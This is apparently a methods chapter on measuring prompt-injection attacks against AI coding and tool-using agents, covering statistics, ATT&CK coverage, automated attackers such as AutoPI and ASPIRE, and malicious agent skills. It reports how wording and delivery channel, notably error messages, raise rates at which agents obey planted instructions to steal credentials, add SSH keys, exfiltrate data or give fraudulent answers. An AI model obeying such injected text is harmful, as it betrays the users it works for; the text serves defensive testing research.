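[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

When p̂ is 0, the lower end is 0 and the upper end simplifies to z²/(n + z²). For 25 runs, the upper end is 3.84 / 28.84, or about 13%, so the results are compatible with an agent that executes one in eight of these skills. Bringing the upper end below 5% would take 73 runs without a success.

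The same applies to very high rates. On the TypeScript project, all three of AIShellJack's Initial Access payloads succeeded, which gives a Wilson interval of 44% to 100%.

A table with many tactics is also more likely to contain a misleading result. If 11 independent rates each have a 95% interval, the chance that at least one interval misses its true rate is 1 − 0.95¹¹, or 43%. A tester who picks the worst tactic after seeing the results should run new cases under that tactic before reporting a specific weakness.

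### Why variants make intervals too narrow

The Wilson formula assumes that the runs are independent, but runs on variants of the same seed usually aren't, because an agent that rejects a command under one description will probably reject it under the others.

Qwen Code's Exfiltration rate of 38.5% comes from 25 successes in 65 runs, but those runs cover only 11 commands. With about six variants per command, the formula applied earlier to CyberSecEval's prompts gives these intervals.

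| Correlation between variants | Effective number of runs | 95% interval for 38.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 65 | 28% to 51% |
| 0.3 | 26 | 22% to 57% |
| 1 (all variants give the same result) | 11 | 17% to 66% |

Yang and colleagues do not report the correlation, so we don't know which row is right. They point out that success rates were similar for skills written by five of the six models and somewhat lower for those written by DeepSeek-R1. This is good evidence that the choice of model matters little. But six descriptions of one upload command can't show how the agent would respond to a different upload command.

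AIShellJack has a similar problem. Its 15 Initial Access runs are three payloads, each tried on five projects, so the 14 successes are weaker evidence than 14 successes with 15 different payloads.

A tester who has the full results can use a cluster bootstrap, which treats the command as the unit of evidence, instead of guessing the correlation. A program draws 11 times at random from the 11 commands, allowing repeats, and includes all the variants of each command it draws. It calculates the rate, repeats the process a few thousand times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. This method is still rough with only 11 commands. The real solution is to write more seeds, because a twelfth exfiltration command would add more information than a seventh description of the first.

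### Resistance, difficulty or wording

Qwen Code's low Exfiltration rate may reflect a safeguard that identifies network commands as outside a local coding task, as Yang and colleagues suggest. However, across all tactics, Qwen Code flagged the command as unsafe in only 13.0% of the 732 failed attacks on it, and as irrelevant to the task in another 10.1%. In the other 77%, it never mentioned the step or mentioned it without committing to run it. Yang and colleagues don't break these reasons down by tactic, so the exfiltration failures could be refusals or oversights.

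Luo and colleagues report a similar pattern in AdvCLI. The success rate averaged 56.8% for Credential Access and 30.0% for Exfiltration across eight combinations of agent and model. They think exfiltration may cause more refusals or more failures partway through because it requires communication with another machine, but only the refusals would show that the agent resisted the attack. The percentages suggest that AdvCLI has only five exfiltration tasks.

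Task difficulty affects Yang and colleagues' results less, because their files supply the command and the agent only has to agree to it, whereas in AIShellJack the agent usually has to write the command. Initial Access still ranks at or near the top in both studies and Exfiltration at or near the bottom, except with Gemini CLI, which agreed to nearly everything. This agreement is only limited confirmation, because both studies take their commands from the same library. In PoisonedSkills, which has different payloads, MiniMax-M2.5 on Claude Code executed 19.5% of the network exfiltration skills, the second-highest rate of its seven groups.

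Wording can change a category's success rate more than either of these. Liu and colleagues tested 20 Collection payloads in Cursor with four altered versions of a template that had succeeded with 15 of them. Two versions succeeded with 17 and 19, while the other two, which gave the agent less reason to act, succeeded with none and one. The agent, tactic and requested actions stayed the same. When the researchers changed the user's request instead, 18 or 19 of the 20 attacks succeeded.

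Rewording the tasks can also change how tactics rank by success rate. On AdvCLI's ordinary technique-based tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 achieved 18.2% of the Credential Access goals and 31.3% of the Command and Control goals. When Luo and colleagues presented the tasks as part of a hacking competition, Credential Access rose to 63.6% and Command and Control stayed at 31.3%. A developer who saw results for only one wording would have focused on the wrong weakness.

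A tester could begin to separate the three explanations by writing a harmless twin for each attack. The twin needs the same tools, permissions and number of steps, but an authorized user openly asks for it. For an attack that uploads a fake password to an unknown server, the twin might upload a public file to an approved one. Suppose an agent completes 30% of exfiltration attacks and 50% of their twins, and 60% of credential attacks and 100% of their twins. In both categories, the attack rate is 60% of the twin rate, so difficulty is enough to explain the gap between the categories. If the agent had completed every twin, difficulty would be a poor explanation.

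The tester would then put every attack into the same few templates, deliver them all through the same channel, and run each combination several times. A statistical model can estimate the separate effects:

log(p / (1 − p)) = tactic + wording + tactic × wording + seed

Here p is the chance that the attack succeeds. The tactic term measures how much the categories differ when the wording is the same. The combined term allows for a wording that helps with one tactic and not another, as the competition framing did for Claude Opus 4.7. The seed term allows some attacks within a tactic to be easier than others. Without it, one unusually easy command could look like a weakness in the whole category. Estimating the seed term requires at least several seeds per tactic, preferably by different writers. Ten seeds for each of 11 tactics, with three templates and three repeats, makes 990 runs, about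 a third of what Yang and colleagues ran on each agent.

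## Measuring how much of a taxonomy a test suite covers

A suite with ten seeds under each of 11 tactics covers all the tactics its authors chose and 73% of the 15 tactics in the current version of ATT&CK. If every seed used a different technique, the suite would also cover 48% of ATT&CK's 227 techniques. All three figures are correct, so a coverage claim means little unless the tester states both the numerator and the denominator.

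### Three ways to count a category

The easiest count is the number of categories with at least one test. It shows what the tester tried, but not how thoroughly.

A stricter count includes only categories with enough tests to estimate a success rate. The number needed depends on the precision the tester wants. With no successes in 35 tests, the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval is just below 10%. A tester who wants to rule out rates above 10% therefore needs at least 35 independent tests in each category, and more if any succeed.

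Testers can also count the categories in which at least one attack succeeded. This count depends on the agent as well as the suite, so a high count may mean that the attacks are good or that the agent is weak.

The PoisonedSkills results differ a good deal between these counts. Qu and colleagues have at least one skill in each of their 15 categories. At least four categories have 35 skills or more, while cryptomining and infrastructure attacks have only a handful between them, so the stricter count is between 4 and 13. The published results break successes down by seven groups of categories. Claude Code ran at least one payload in four groups with Claude Sonnet 4.6, five with GLM-4.7 and all seven with MiniMax-M2.5, using the same skills for each model.

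### Choosing the denominator

In their abstract, Qu and colleagues describe the skills as covering "15 MITRE ATT&CK categories". These categories are the researchers' own list, and their experts wrote seeds for every category on it, so full coverage was almost certain from the start. A reader could easily think that ATT&CK has 15 categories and the suite covers them all, especially now that ATT&CK has 15 tactics.

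| What the suite covers | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 15 categories | 15 on the researchers' own list | 100% |
| 7 tactics | 14 in ATT&CK at the time | 50% |
| 12 techniques, tested directly or through a sub-technique | 222 | 5.4% |
| 13 distinct identifiers | 697 techniques and sub-techniques | 1.9% |

The last two rows use MITRE's official counts for v19, which came out in the same month as PoisonedSkills. With the 706 entries in v20, the share in the last row would be 1.8%. The 13 identifiers count as only 12 techniques because one of them, Unix Shell, is a sub-technique of another, Command and Scripting Interpreter.

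A share of 1.9% may be reasonable, because many ATT&CK entries apply only to Windows or to network equipment that a coding agent never touches. A suite that tested all 77 techniques that AdvCLI found workable in its containers would arguably cover what an agent can do in that environment, even though it would leave most of ATT&CK untested. Testers who leave unworkable techniques out of the total should publish the list of exclusions. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a technique is missing because it can't work in that environment or because nobody wrote a test for it.

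### What an omitted category can hide

An attacker needs only one kind of attack that works, so an agent's weakest category matters more than its average. Suppose an agent survives 95% of persistence attacks, 90% of credential thefts and 60% of exfiltration attacks. With all three categories in the test suite, the lowest survival rate is 60%. Without exfiltration, the lowest rate is 90%, and the agent looks much safer than it is. Leaving out persistence instead would keep the lowest rate at 60%.

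Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, express this as an inequality:

min R_c over the tested categories ≥ min R_c over all categories

R_c is the agent's survival rate against the best attacker who uses only category c. Adding a category to a suite can only lower the minimum R_c or leave it unchanged, so omitting one can make an agent look stronger by this measure, but never weaker. An omission can move an average in either direction. The three rates above average 81.7%, but they average 92.5% without exfiltration and 75% without persistence.

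The inequality holds for true rates, but measured rates also vary by chance. If the agent's true survival rate were 90% in all three categories and a tester ran ten attacks in each, the lowest of the three measured rates would average about 82%. So although missing categories make an agent look stronger than it is, having few attacks in each category can have the opposite effect.

A suite can also include a category without testing it thoroughly. Damianakis and Psounis cite results from Google DeepMind in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood an adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios after 150 attempts. When the attacker was limited to one form of structural spoofing, the figure fell to 36%. The unrestricted attacker could presumably have used the same technique, so its search must have explored it too little.

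### How AutoPI searches PIAtlas

Damianakis and Psounis released AutoPI in November 2026. It is an automated attacker designed to find many kinds of working prompt injection, and it uses their own taxonomy, PIAtlas, as a checklist.

Each scenario combines a user's task with a harmful goal that AutoPI tries to achieve through indirect prompt injection. AutoPI can't access the agent's internals, but it can access the user's task and, after each attempt, the agent's actions and the attack's outcome. Real attackers would rarely have this much information, so the success rates don't estimate the risk in ordinary use.

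The full search has three steps:

1. Try a fixed seed, which is one of AgentDojo's standard attacks.
2. Sweep the taxonomy. A generator model receives the definition of each sub-technique in turn and writes one injection that uses it. PIAtlas lists 131 sub-techniques, and Damianakis and Psounis added an entry for a technique that had none, which makes 132.
3. Refine the failures. A judge model reads the record of a failed attempt, chooses a reason from a fixed list and adds a sentence of explanation. The generator then writes up to three new versions that keep the same sub-technique.

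This allows up to 1 + 132 + (132 × 3) = 529 attempts per scenario, although the search stops at the first success. Damianakis and Psounis also tested a sweep without refinement, which takes up to 133 attempts, and a search that only refines the seed, which takes up to 601.

Damianakis and Psounis mainly attacked Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, on AgentDojo's 949 scenarios. The same model served as AutoPI's generator and judge. They also attacked Qwen on the 41 scenarios of IPI Arena, a benchmark that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI use in their safety reports. A smaller test used Claude Haiku 5.5 on 97 of the AgentDojo scenarios.

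They compared AutoPI with three recent attackers. PIMiner builds a library of strategies in advance, in this experiment by attacking Qwen on AgentDojo. Climbing the Hill (CtH) uses reinforcement learning to train an attacking model against a series of increasingly robust targets. AutoDojo needs no training and uses a language model to improve its injections as it goes, but it doesn't support AgentDojo's largest and hardest group of scenarios.

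### Coverage of 31 techniques

A technique counts as covered if at least one successful injection uses it. The table gives the results for Qwen on AgentDojo.

| Attacker | Scenarios broken | Techniques, of 34 | Sub-techniques, of 132 | Techniques in 98 successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, full search | 42.9% | 31 | 78 | 22.9 |
| AutoPI, sweep only | 24.4% | 26 | 54 | 21.3 |
| AutoPI, seed refinement only | 68.2% | 20 | 35 | 14.9 |
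| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 | 48 | 20.4 |
| CtH | 84.1% | 21 | 38 | 16.5 |
| AutoDojo | 62.2% of the scenarios it supports | 21 | 38 | 18.9 |
| Fixed seed | 10.4% | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |

In the comparison of the percentage of scenarios broken, each attacker had at most the computing budget of AutoPI's full search, except AutoDojo, which used about three times its share. The technique counts come from longer runs, in which the three rivals had more than an equal share of computing.

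AutoPI's full search covered nine more techniques than any rival, although CtH broke about twice as many scenarios. CtH relied heavily on a few methods, and over 99% of its successes included a claim of authority.

AutoPI's lead is much smaller when every attacker has the same number of successes. Damianakis and Psounis repeatedly drew 98 successes at random from each attacker and counted the techniques in them. AutoPI averaged 22.9 techniques and PIMiner 20.4. Many of AutoPI's 31 techniques must have worked only rarely, since a small sample often misses them. In a count of techniques, one that succeeded once by luck counts as much as one that works in hundreds of scenarios.

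The three techniques that AutoPI missed all worked for at least one rival, so the target was vulnerable to all 34, and the misses reflect the limits of AutoPI's search rather than the strength of the agent. The same limits may explain many of the 54 sub-techniques for which it found no successful attack. The search stops at the first success, so it tries sub-techniques late in the order less often, and most kinds of obfuscation come near the end.

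Results on the harder target, Claude Haiku 5.5, are much less certain. AutoPI's full search broke six of the 97 scenarios, while CtH and PIMiner broke five each. AutoPI's successes covered five of the six PIAtlas classes, compared with four for CtH and one for AutoDojo, which the abstract reports as 25% to 400% higher coverage. But AutoPI's fixed seed alone broke four scenarios and covered three classes, so the two classes added by the full search come from very few attacks.

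### Success rate against variety

AutoPI's strategies differ in how often they succeed and how varied their successes are. Given the same 529 attempts per scenario, refining the seed broke 67.0% of the AgentDojo scenarios using 20 techniques, while the full search broke 42.9% using 31.

The seed was a strong attack on AgentDojo, so small changes to it often worked. But 99% of the successful variants kept at least one of the seed's techniques, and no new technique appeared after the first 100 attempts. Most attempts in the full search used constructions that worked less often, and its coverage rose from 24 techniques after 100 attempts to 31 after 529.

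On IPI Arena, the trade-off disappeared because the same seed broke none of the 41 scenarios. Refining the seed broke 12 scenarios and covered three classes, while the full search broke 14 and covered four. These differences are small, but they suggest that refinement alone is a good choice only when the tester starts with an attack that suits the target.

A tester who wants to know whether an agent can be broken in a given scenario should look for the highest success rate, but one who plans to train a model on the successful attacks also needs variety. Damianakis and Psounis cite a study in which the success rate of an unfamiliar kind of attack rose from 25.7% to 30.7% after attacks clustered around two templates were added to a model's training. They have not yet tested whether training on AutoPI's more varied attacks would do better.

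A tester with enough resources can run both the full search and seed refinement, which together broke 70.6% of the AgentDojo scenarios and covered 32 techniques.

### One taxonomy for searching and scoring

AutoPI generates its attacks from the PIAtlas taxonomy and is scored on how much of that taxonomy it covers. The same two people created both. AutoPI therefore has an advantage over rival attackers that were not given the taxonomy. Inventing a construction outside PIAtlas would not raise an attacker's coverage score.

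Damianakis and Psounis took several steps to limit this problem. Claude Opus 5.5 labelled each successful injection three times without seeing which attacker wrote it or which sub-technique AutoPI had targeted. A label counted if at least two of the three agreed. AutoPI received credit only for the labelled sub-technique, even if it had targeted a different one. In its sweep, 27% of the labelled successes did not show the sub-technique that the generator had been told to use.

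They also measured variety without the taxonomy, by calculating the distance between the injections' numerical representations. AutoPI and PIMiner scored almost the same under the representation that Damianakis and Psounis had used for PIAtlas, and PIMiner scored highest under another. On the scenarios that the fixed seed could not break, AutoPI's full search scored highest under both. This is reasonable evidence that AutoPI's attacks are varied, but it doesn't support a lead as large as 31 techniques to 22.

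The labelling model's safety filter could also have lowered the measured coverage of PIMiner and CtH. It blocked some requests, which left 10% of PIMiner's broken scenarios and 5% of CtH's out of the count, but almost none of AutoPI's. The scoring also helps PIMiner against AutoPI, because an injection that combines several techniques earns credit for all of them. On IPI Arena, PIMiner's injections averaged 5.2 techniques and AutoPI's averaged 1.6. In samples of eight successes, PIMiner covered 16.9 techniques and AutoPI covered 8.8.

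A stronger test would score every attacker with a taxonomy that someone else wrote. Until someone runs that test, AutoPI's result is best read as coverage of 31 of the 34 techniques on its own list, not 91% of the ways to construct an injection.

### ASPIRE's count of unique vulnerabilities

Researchers can also count distinct successes without a fixed list. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated tester, developed mainly at Google, that looks for new combinations of a harmful consequence, an injection method and an environment that contains the injected text, such as an inbox or a calendar. Each combination that succeeds counts as one unique vulnerability, no matter how many times it succeeds. If the same method and consequence also work in a different environment, that counts as another.

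ASPIRE has two components that propose tests. Explore looks for consequences it has not yet achieved, while Exploit repairs near misses and extends attacks that already work. He et al. tested the components separately and together.

| Search | Tests that succeeded | Unique vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Explore only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Exploit only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

Exploit had a higher success rate than Explore but found fewer than a third as many vulnerabilities. A developer who compared the two only by success rate would choose Exploit and miss most of the vulnerabilities.

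The two measures can also rank defences differently. He et al. ran ASPIRE in the AgentDojo and AgentDyn environments, first without a defence and then with each of three defences.

| Defence | Success rate, AgentDojo | Success rate, AgentDyn | Unique vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 37.8% | 96 |
| Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text | 45.9% | 36.3% | 89 |
| MELON | 51.0% | 30.6% | 78 |
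| PI-Guard, which detects injections | 42.0% | 29.8% | 84 |

PI-Guard reduced the success rate most on both benchmarks, but MELON removed more unique vulnerabilities. All six injection methods still worked against every defence. Small differences in these counts may be due to chance. For example, ASPIRE exploited 58 of the agents' action tools with Spotlighting in place and 52 without a defence, and Spotlighting is unlikely to have exposed new tools.

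Nobody knows how many vulnerabilities exist, so there is no total to divide the 96 by. The count also depends on how finely ASPIRE's model distinguishes consequences. If it treated stealing a password and stealing an access key as different consequences, it could report two vulnerabilities where another tester would report one.

The percentages that He and colleagues do give also depend on the choice of denominator. They describe ASPIRE's coverage as nearly complete, at 98.4% of tools and all environments, but the 98.4% covers only the tools that agents use to read content (60 of 61). For the tools that change something, which cause most of the harm, coverage is 57.8% (52 of 90). The total number of environments is also unclear, because one table gives 27 and another lists 40 with successful attacks.

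He and colleagues also measure how evenly the vulnerabilities are spread across categories, using normalized entropy:

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ / ln K

Here pₖ is the share of cases in category k, and K is the number of categories. The score is 1 if every category has the same share and 0 if one category contains every case. ASPIRE scored 0.90 for consequences with Gemini 3.7 Flash as the attacking model, but 0.59 with the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, because the successes were concentrated in fewer kinds of harm.

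Normalized entropy also depends on how many categories are in the list. The skills in PoisonedSkills are distributed across seven groups with a normalized entropy of 0.78, even though nearly half are in one group. Adding seven empty categories would lower the score to 0.58 without any change in the skills.

### Variation inside one category

An agent can also resist some attacks in a category and carry out others. *CARI*, an October study by Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), tested ten attacks based on ATT&CK. The attacker controls a service that several developers share and plants instructions in the error messages that the service returns to another developer's coding agent. An attack succeeds only if the agent completes the intended action.

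Codex and Claude Code resisted three of the ten attacks much more often than the others. Fu and colleagues then reworded those three without changing the goal, the trigger or the success check. Each percentage comes from 15 trials.

| Goal | Codex, original | Codex, reworded | Claude Code, original | Claude Code, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect local account information | 13.3% | 73.3% | 0% | 40.0% |
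| Change file permissions | 0% | 46.7% | 0% | 40.0% |
| Add a fake SSH key | 0% | 33.3% | 0% | 40.0% |

The largest increase, from 13.3% to 73.3%, is a change from two successes to 11. The 95% intervals are roughly 4% to 38% and 48% to 89%, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The results show that a low success rate can reflect resistance to one wording rather than to the action itself. They don't show how much wording matters for attacks in general, because Fu and colleagues reworded only the least successful attacks.

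Rewording a test can change coverage as well as the success rate. In ATT&CK, adding an SSH key to keep access to a machine belongs to Persistence. If this were a suite's only Persistence test, the new wording would add Persistence to the categories in which an attack succeeded.

Success rates vary as much between goals within a tactic as they do between wordings. Collecting account information, IP addresses and network settings from a machine would all normally count as Discovery. With the original wordings, Codex carried out 13.3%, 100% and 80.0% of these attacks, respectively, and Claude Code carried out 0%, 100% and 93.3%. Each agent therefore averages 64.4% for Discovery, which isn't close to its rate for any of the three attacks.

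An attack's success also depends on where the agent encounters the text. In another experiment, Fu and colleagues placed identical text in a document, a log file or an error message that the agent's own action had triggered. They used three attacks and made sure that the agent read the text each time. With GPT-5.4-mini, the success rate was 8.9% for the document, 35.6% for the log and 93.3% for the error message. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 2.2%, 57.8% and 97.8%. A suite that used only documents would have made both models look fairly safe from attacks that nearly always worked through error messages.

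Repeating one test adds less coverage than varying its wording. If an agent is vulnerable to a fifth of the possible wordings of an attack, a tester who picks one at random has an 80% chance of missing the weakness. Running that test 15 times would hardly help if the agent responds consistently. With ten wordings picked independently, the chance falls to 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A coverage table should therefore give the number of different goals, wordings and delivery channels in each category, as well as the number of runs.

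## What ATT&amp;CK leaves out and how its revisions affect test suites

Adding more goals, wordings and delivery channels to each category doesn't cover attacks that have no category. ATT&CK omits some attacks by design, because MITRE mostly waits until attackers have used a method before adding it. MITRE also revises some existing categories, which can make old and new test results hard to compare.

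### The delay before an attack gets an entry

MITRE (2026) describes ATT&CK as "grounded in real-world observations", so a new entry usually has to wait for reports of real attacks. MITRE also allows entries based on published research, but the research has to resemble common attacks, so this exception helps least with attacks unlike any seen before.

An attack technique can go years without its own ATT&CK entry. Researchers demonstrated indirect prompt injection in early 2023, but more than three years later, v19 had no separate entry for prompt injection. According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog*, a new v19 entry on invisible Unicode characters mentioned prompt injection as one of the things attackers hide with them. Other new entries in v19 covered attackers' own use of AI, for example to research a target or write fake job adverts.

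MITRE added Indirect Prompt Injection (T1698) and Direct Prompt Injection (T1699) in v20, according to Rees. The Japanese trade report *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026) also lists data theft through AI agents among the additions. ATLAS had an entry for such theft a year earlier, in MITRE's October 2025 update.

The delay matters less for payloads than for delivery. In a talk listed in the programme of MITRE's *ATT&CKcon 6.0*, Brian Donohue of the security company Red Canary argues that attackers have relied on the same few techniques for years. If he is right, ATT&CK can be slow to add new ways into an agent and still be a good guide to what an attacker will do afterwards. But his claim is about intrusions in general, and attackers who work through agents may develop different habits.

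The new entries also create a labelling problem. Rees's copy of the matrix puts both kinds of prompt injection under Execution. If a tester applies T1698 to every case in a suite of indirect injections, every case will count as an Execution test, whether it steals passwords or deletes files, and the success rate for Execution will be the same as the rate for the whole suite. Adding a separate label for the payload would avoid this.

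### What coverage means in security products

Security companies used ATT&CK coverage as a measure before anyone applied it to AI agents. *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud et al., USENIX Security 2024) studies products that monitor laptops and servers for signs of an attack. Vendors label each detection rule with the ATT&CK technique it is meant to catch, and customers often judge how well a product protects them by the number of techniques that have a rule.

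Virkud and colleagues compared three commercial sets of rules, from Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic, with Sigma, a set that volunteers write. They asked whether anyone could write rules for the techniques that had none. They also compared the labels for 37 specific threats that at least two of the products had rules for.

Research on detection products has found that many ATT&CK techniques can't be turned into detection rules, so full coverage isn't a realistic goal, and that two products can cover the same technique without detecting the same threats. Similarly, two test suites for agents can both cover Credential Access when one tests access to passwords in files and the other tests access to keys in a program's memory.

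The comparison is imperfect because a successful test shows that at least one attack works, whereas a detection rule may never have caught anything. But neither shows much about the rest of the technique, which is a good reason to follow Rees's advice to students and treat the matrix as "a vocabulary, not a checklist".

Coverage could also appear to fall after an ATT&CK update even though every detection rule still worked. Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19* explains that the company's coverage page leaves out custom rules with a retired tactic or technique.

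### How v19 split Defense Evasion

Until April 2026, the tactic Defense Evasion (TA0005) included both hiding from security tools and disabling them. In v19, MITRE replaced it with Stealth, which covers hiding and keeps the identifier TA0005, and Defense Impairment (TA0112), which covers disabling or breaking defences. According to Elastic, a few techniques moved to Execution, Lateral Movement or Privilege Escalation instead.

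An old Defense Evasion result can therefore belong in several places. The table gives examples, based on Elastic's guide and Rees's copy of the v20 matrix.

| Old entry under Defense Evasion | What an agent might do | Where the behaviour belongs now |
|---|---|---|
| Disable or Modify Tools (T1562.001) | Switch off a malware scanner | Defense Impairment, as T1685 |
| Impair Command History Logging (T1562.003) | Stop the shell from recording commands | Defense Impairment, as T1690 |
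| File and Directory Permissions Modification (T1222) | Let every user edit a protected file | Defense Impairment |
| Indicator Removal (T1070) | Delete a malicious script after running it | Stealth |
| Traffic Signaling (T1205) | Install a program that waits for a network signal | Stealth and Persistence, among others |
| Deploy Container (T1610) | Start a container to run malicious code | Execution |
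| No technique recorded | Unknown | Someone has to look at the test again |

A tester who recorded techniques can update most labels by looking up the techniques. In Rees's copy, Stealth has 31 techniques and Defense Impairment has 18, and none appears under both. Results that give only a tactic are harder to update. For example, nobody can calculate a rate for Stealth from AIShellJack's rate for Defense Evasion unless the researchers go back to their 113 payloads.

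Elastic tells its customers to sort the remaining rules by intent. In an agent test, this should mean the attacker's intent, because an agent can follow a planted instruction to delete a log without any information about why the attacker wants it deleted. Whoever wrote the test knows its purpose and is best placed to relabel it.

Some old labels were already wrong, such as those on 572 PoisonedSkills cases. Sorting these cases into Stealth and Defense Impairment would replace one wrong label with another.

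### Why trends can break

Stealth reuses TA0005, the identifier that Defense Evasion had, so a program that tracks results by identifier will combine the two categories without reporting an error. In Elastic's product, security alerts keep their original labels, so a search for TA0005 can return old Defense Evasion alerts together with new Stealth ones.

Suppose a suite has 100 Defense Evasion (TA0005) tests. Sixty are about hiding, and an agent carries out 80% of them. Thirty are about disabling defences, and it carries out 40% of those. The other ten use techniques that have moved to other tactics, and it carries out 50% of those. The old rate for TA0005 is (48 + 12 + 5) / 100 = 65%. After relabelling, TA0005 contains only the 60 hiding tests, and its rate is 80%. On a chart, the agent would appear to have become much worse, although its behaviour had not changed.

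Combining Stealth and Defense Impairment doesn't fully restore the old category. In the example, the combined rate would be 60 / 90 = 67%, because ten of the old tests are in neither category. MITRE has also added techniques that were never in Defense Evasion, such as Exploitation for Defense Impairment.

The total number of techniques changes too. Enterprise had 211 techniques in v17, released in April 2025, and has 227 in v20. If a suite covered 77 techniques in both versions, its coverage would fall from 36.5% to 33.9%.

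Testers can avoid most of these problems by storing the ATT&CK version, the technique and a record of the agent's actions alongside each test result. MITRE keeps old versions of the catalogue online, so a team can stay on one version for comparisons over time and use the current one for everything else. Each release also includes a machine-readable list of changes. Even so, Root.cz's *Postřehy z bezpečnosti*, a Czech security column, warned that practically any automated tool that works with ATT&CK would need fairly extensive changes for v19.

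Published research takes time to catch up with ATT&CK's revisions. Yang and colleagues reported results for Defense Evasion in August 2026, four months after MITRE retired it. A reader who looks up TA0005 today will find a narrower category than the one used in their tests, though this doesn't make their results wrong.

### Harm to the user's task

ATT&CK describes harm to computer systems and the data on them. An agent can also harm the person it works for without damaging either.

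A prompt injection might make an agent abandon the user's task for someone else's. ATT&CK has an entry for the injection but no good one for this result. For example, a user asks for a comparison of suppliers, and an instruction on one supplier's website makes the agent write an advertisement instead. The user gets nothing useful, but the agent hasn't stolen a password or damaged a file.

A biased recommendation is harder to detect, because the agent seems to have done its job. Suppose a user asks which of three accounting programs to buy, and a web page contains a hidden instruction to prefer one. Inspecting the machine, which works well for most ATT&CK payloads, would find nothing. A single answer wouldn't show whether the instruction had any effect either, since the recommended program may be a good choice anyway. A tester would have to run the same request many times with and without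 the hidden instruction. If the agent recommended that program in 30 of 100 runs without the instruction and 70 of 100 runs with it, the attack would have changed the answer in about 40% of cases.

An unauthorised purchase fits ATT&CK a little better. The Financial Theft technique is a reasonable match if the attacker receives the money. But an agent might buy an expensive product from an honest shop, using the user's account and a payment method the user had given it. If the user only asked for prices, the purchase is harmful even though every step looks like normal use.

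A case study that Zenity Labs contributed to ATLAS shows how such an attack could work in an office. A user asks Microsoft 365 Copilot for a supplier's bank details, and text planted by an attacker makes the assistant give a fraudulent answer. The user may then send the money voluntarily, so the attacker never needs to take over anyone's account. ATT&CK's Financial Theft technique covers the outcome, but a test that looked only for unusual commands or stolen files would record the agent as safe.

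### How far ATLAS and OWASP fill the gap

MITRE's October 2025 update to ATLAS added several attacks on agents, including poisoning an agent's memory, changing its configuration, stealing credentials from that configuration, and sending data out through its tools. OWASP's list for agents, published in December 2025, covers ten broad risks.

The table shows rough matches for the harms discussed here. Another tester might choose differently, especially in the OWASP column, where the risks overlap.

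| Harm | ATT&CK | ATLAS | OWASP list for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| False instruction stored in the agent's memory | No close match | AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory | Memory and Context Poisoning |
| Password stolen from the agent's settings | Credential Access | Credentials from AI Agent Configuration | Identity and Privilege Abuse |
| Redirected task | Only the prompt injection | Only the prompt injection | Agent Goal Hijack |
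| Biased recommendation | No close match unless stored data changes | External Harms, a broad entry | Human-Agent Trust Exploitation |
| Unauthorised purchase | Financial Theft, if the attacker profits | AI Agent Tool Invocation and External Harms | Tool Misuse and Exploitation |
| Harmful action that no attacker requested | The actions only | The actions only, if they match an entry | Rogue Agents |

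ATLAS is most useful when the agent itself is the target. For example, a false instruction in an agent's memory can affect later conversations, much as a scheduled task can affect a computer after a restart. A tester who only searched the machine for new scheduled tasks would miss the instruction.

ATLAS is less useful for the redirected task and the biased recommendation, because its entries mostly describe how an attacker reaches or uses an AI system. This fits what Damianakis and Psounis found about ATLAS, although they studied how attacks are constructed, not how users are harmed.

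ATLAS coverage also means something different from ATT&CK coverage. ATLAS accepts attacks that researchers have only demonstrated, so a test for one of them doesn't show that criminals use it. Cunningham (2026), who works at MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, describes an expansion of ATLAS that lets users filter techniques by maturity. Testers could use this to report attacks seen in practice separately from those seen only in research.

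MITRE's ATLAS data file links tactics such as Reconnaissance to their ATT&CK counterparts by identifier. A link to TA0005 would now lead to Stealth, so a tester who combines the two catalogues has to record the version of both.

Every row in the table fits somewhere in OWASP's list, but the list's ten entries are broad. Agent Goal Hijack could refer to an unwanted advertisement or the deletion of a company's records. A suite could cover all ten risks with ten tests, so the list is better for finding missing subjects than for measuring how thoroughly a suite tests each one.

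### Malicious skills that need several labels

The tests described so far mostly give an attack one main category, but real malicious skills often don't fit this pattern. For *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind AIShellJack, collected 98,380 agent skills from two public registries.

A program first flagged 4,287 skills that contained suspicious patterns. The researchers ran these in isolated containers with fake credentials, and 762 did something suspicious. Two researchers reviewed those and confirmed 157 as malicious. The registries removed all 157 after receiving the report.

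The team sorted the harmful features of each skill into six phases adapted from ATT&CK. The average skill covered 2.9 phases, 68.2% covered three or more, and one covered all six.

| Phase | Malicious skills | Share of 157 |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | 118 | 75.2% |
| Impact | 109 | 69.4% |
| Credential Access | 107 | 68.2% |
| Exfiltration | 90 | 57.3% |
| Defense Evasion | 25 | 15.9% |
| Reconnaissance | 12 | 7.6% |

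These counts add up to 461. If each skill had only one label, the total would be 157, and the other 304 labels would be lost. One skill in the study, Flow Nexus, collected passwords and other credentials and sent them to an address it presented as an analytics service. It needs both the Credential Access and Exfiltration labels to show that it stole credentials and sent them elsewhere.

The combination can also make a skill malicious. One program may have a good reason to read an access key, and another to send data to an outside service. Liu and colleagues found that 58 of the 157 skills both collected credentials and transmitted data. A suite that tests the two actions separately could penalize an agent for legitimate work and still not test whether the agent notices the dangerous combination.

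One reason to be careful with the 68.2% is that a single attacker, working from templates, produced 54.1% of the malicious skills, or about 85 of them. If all 85 covered three or more phases, only 22 of the other 72 did, but that number could be as high as 72. The study is therefore good evidence about the skills in these registries, but weaker evidence about how different attackers work.

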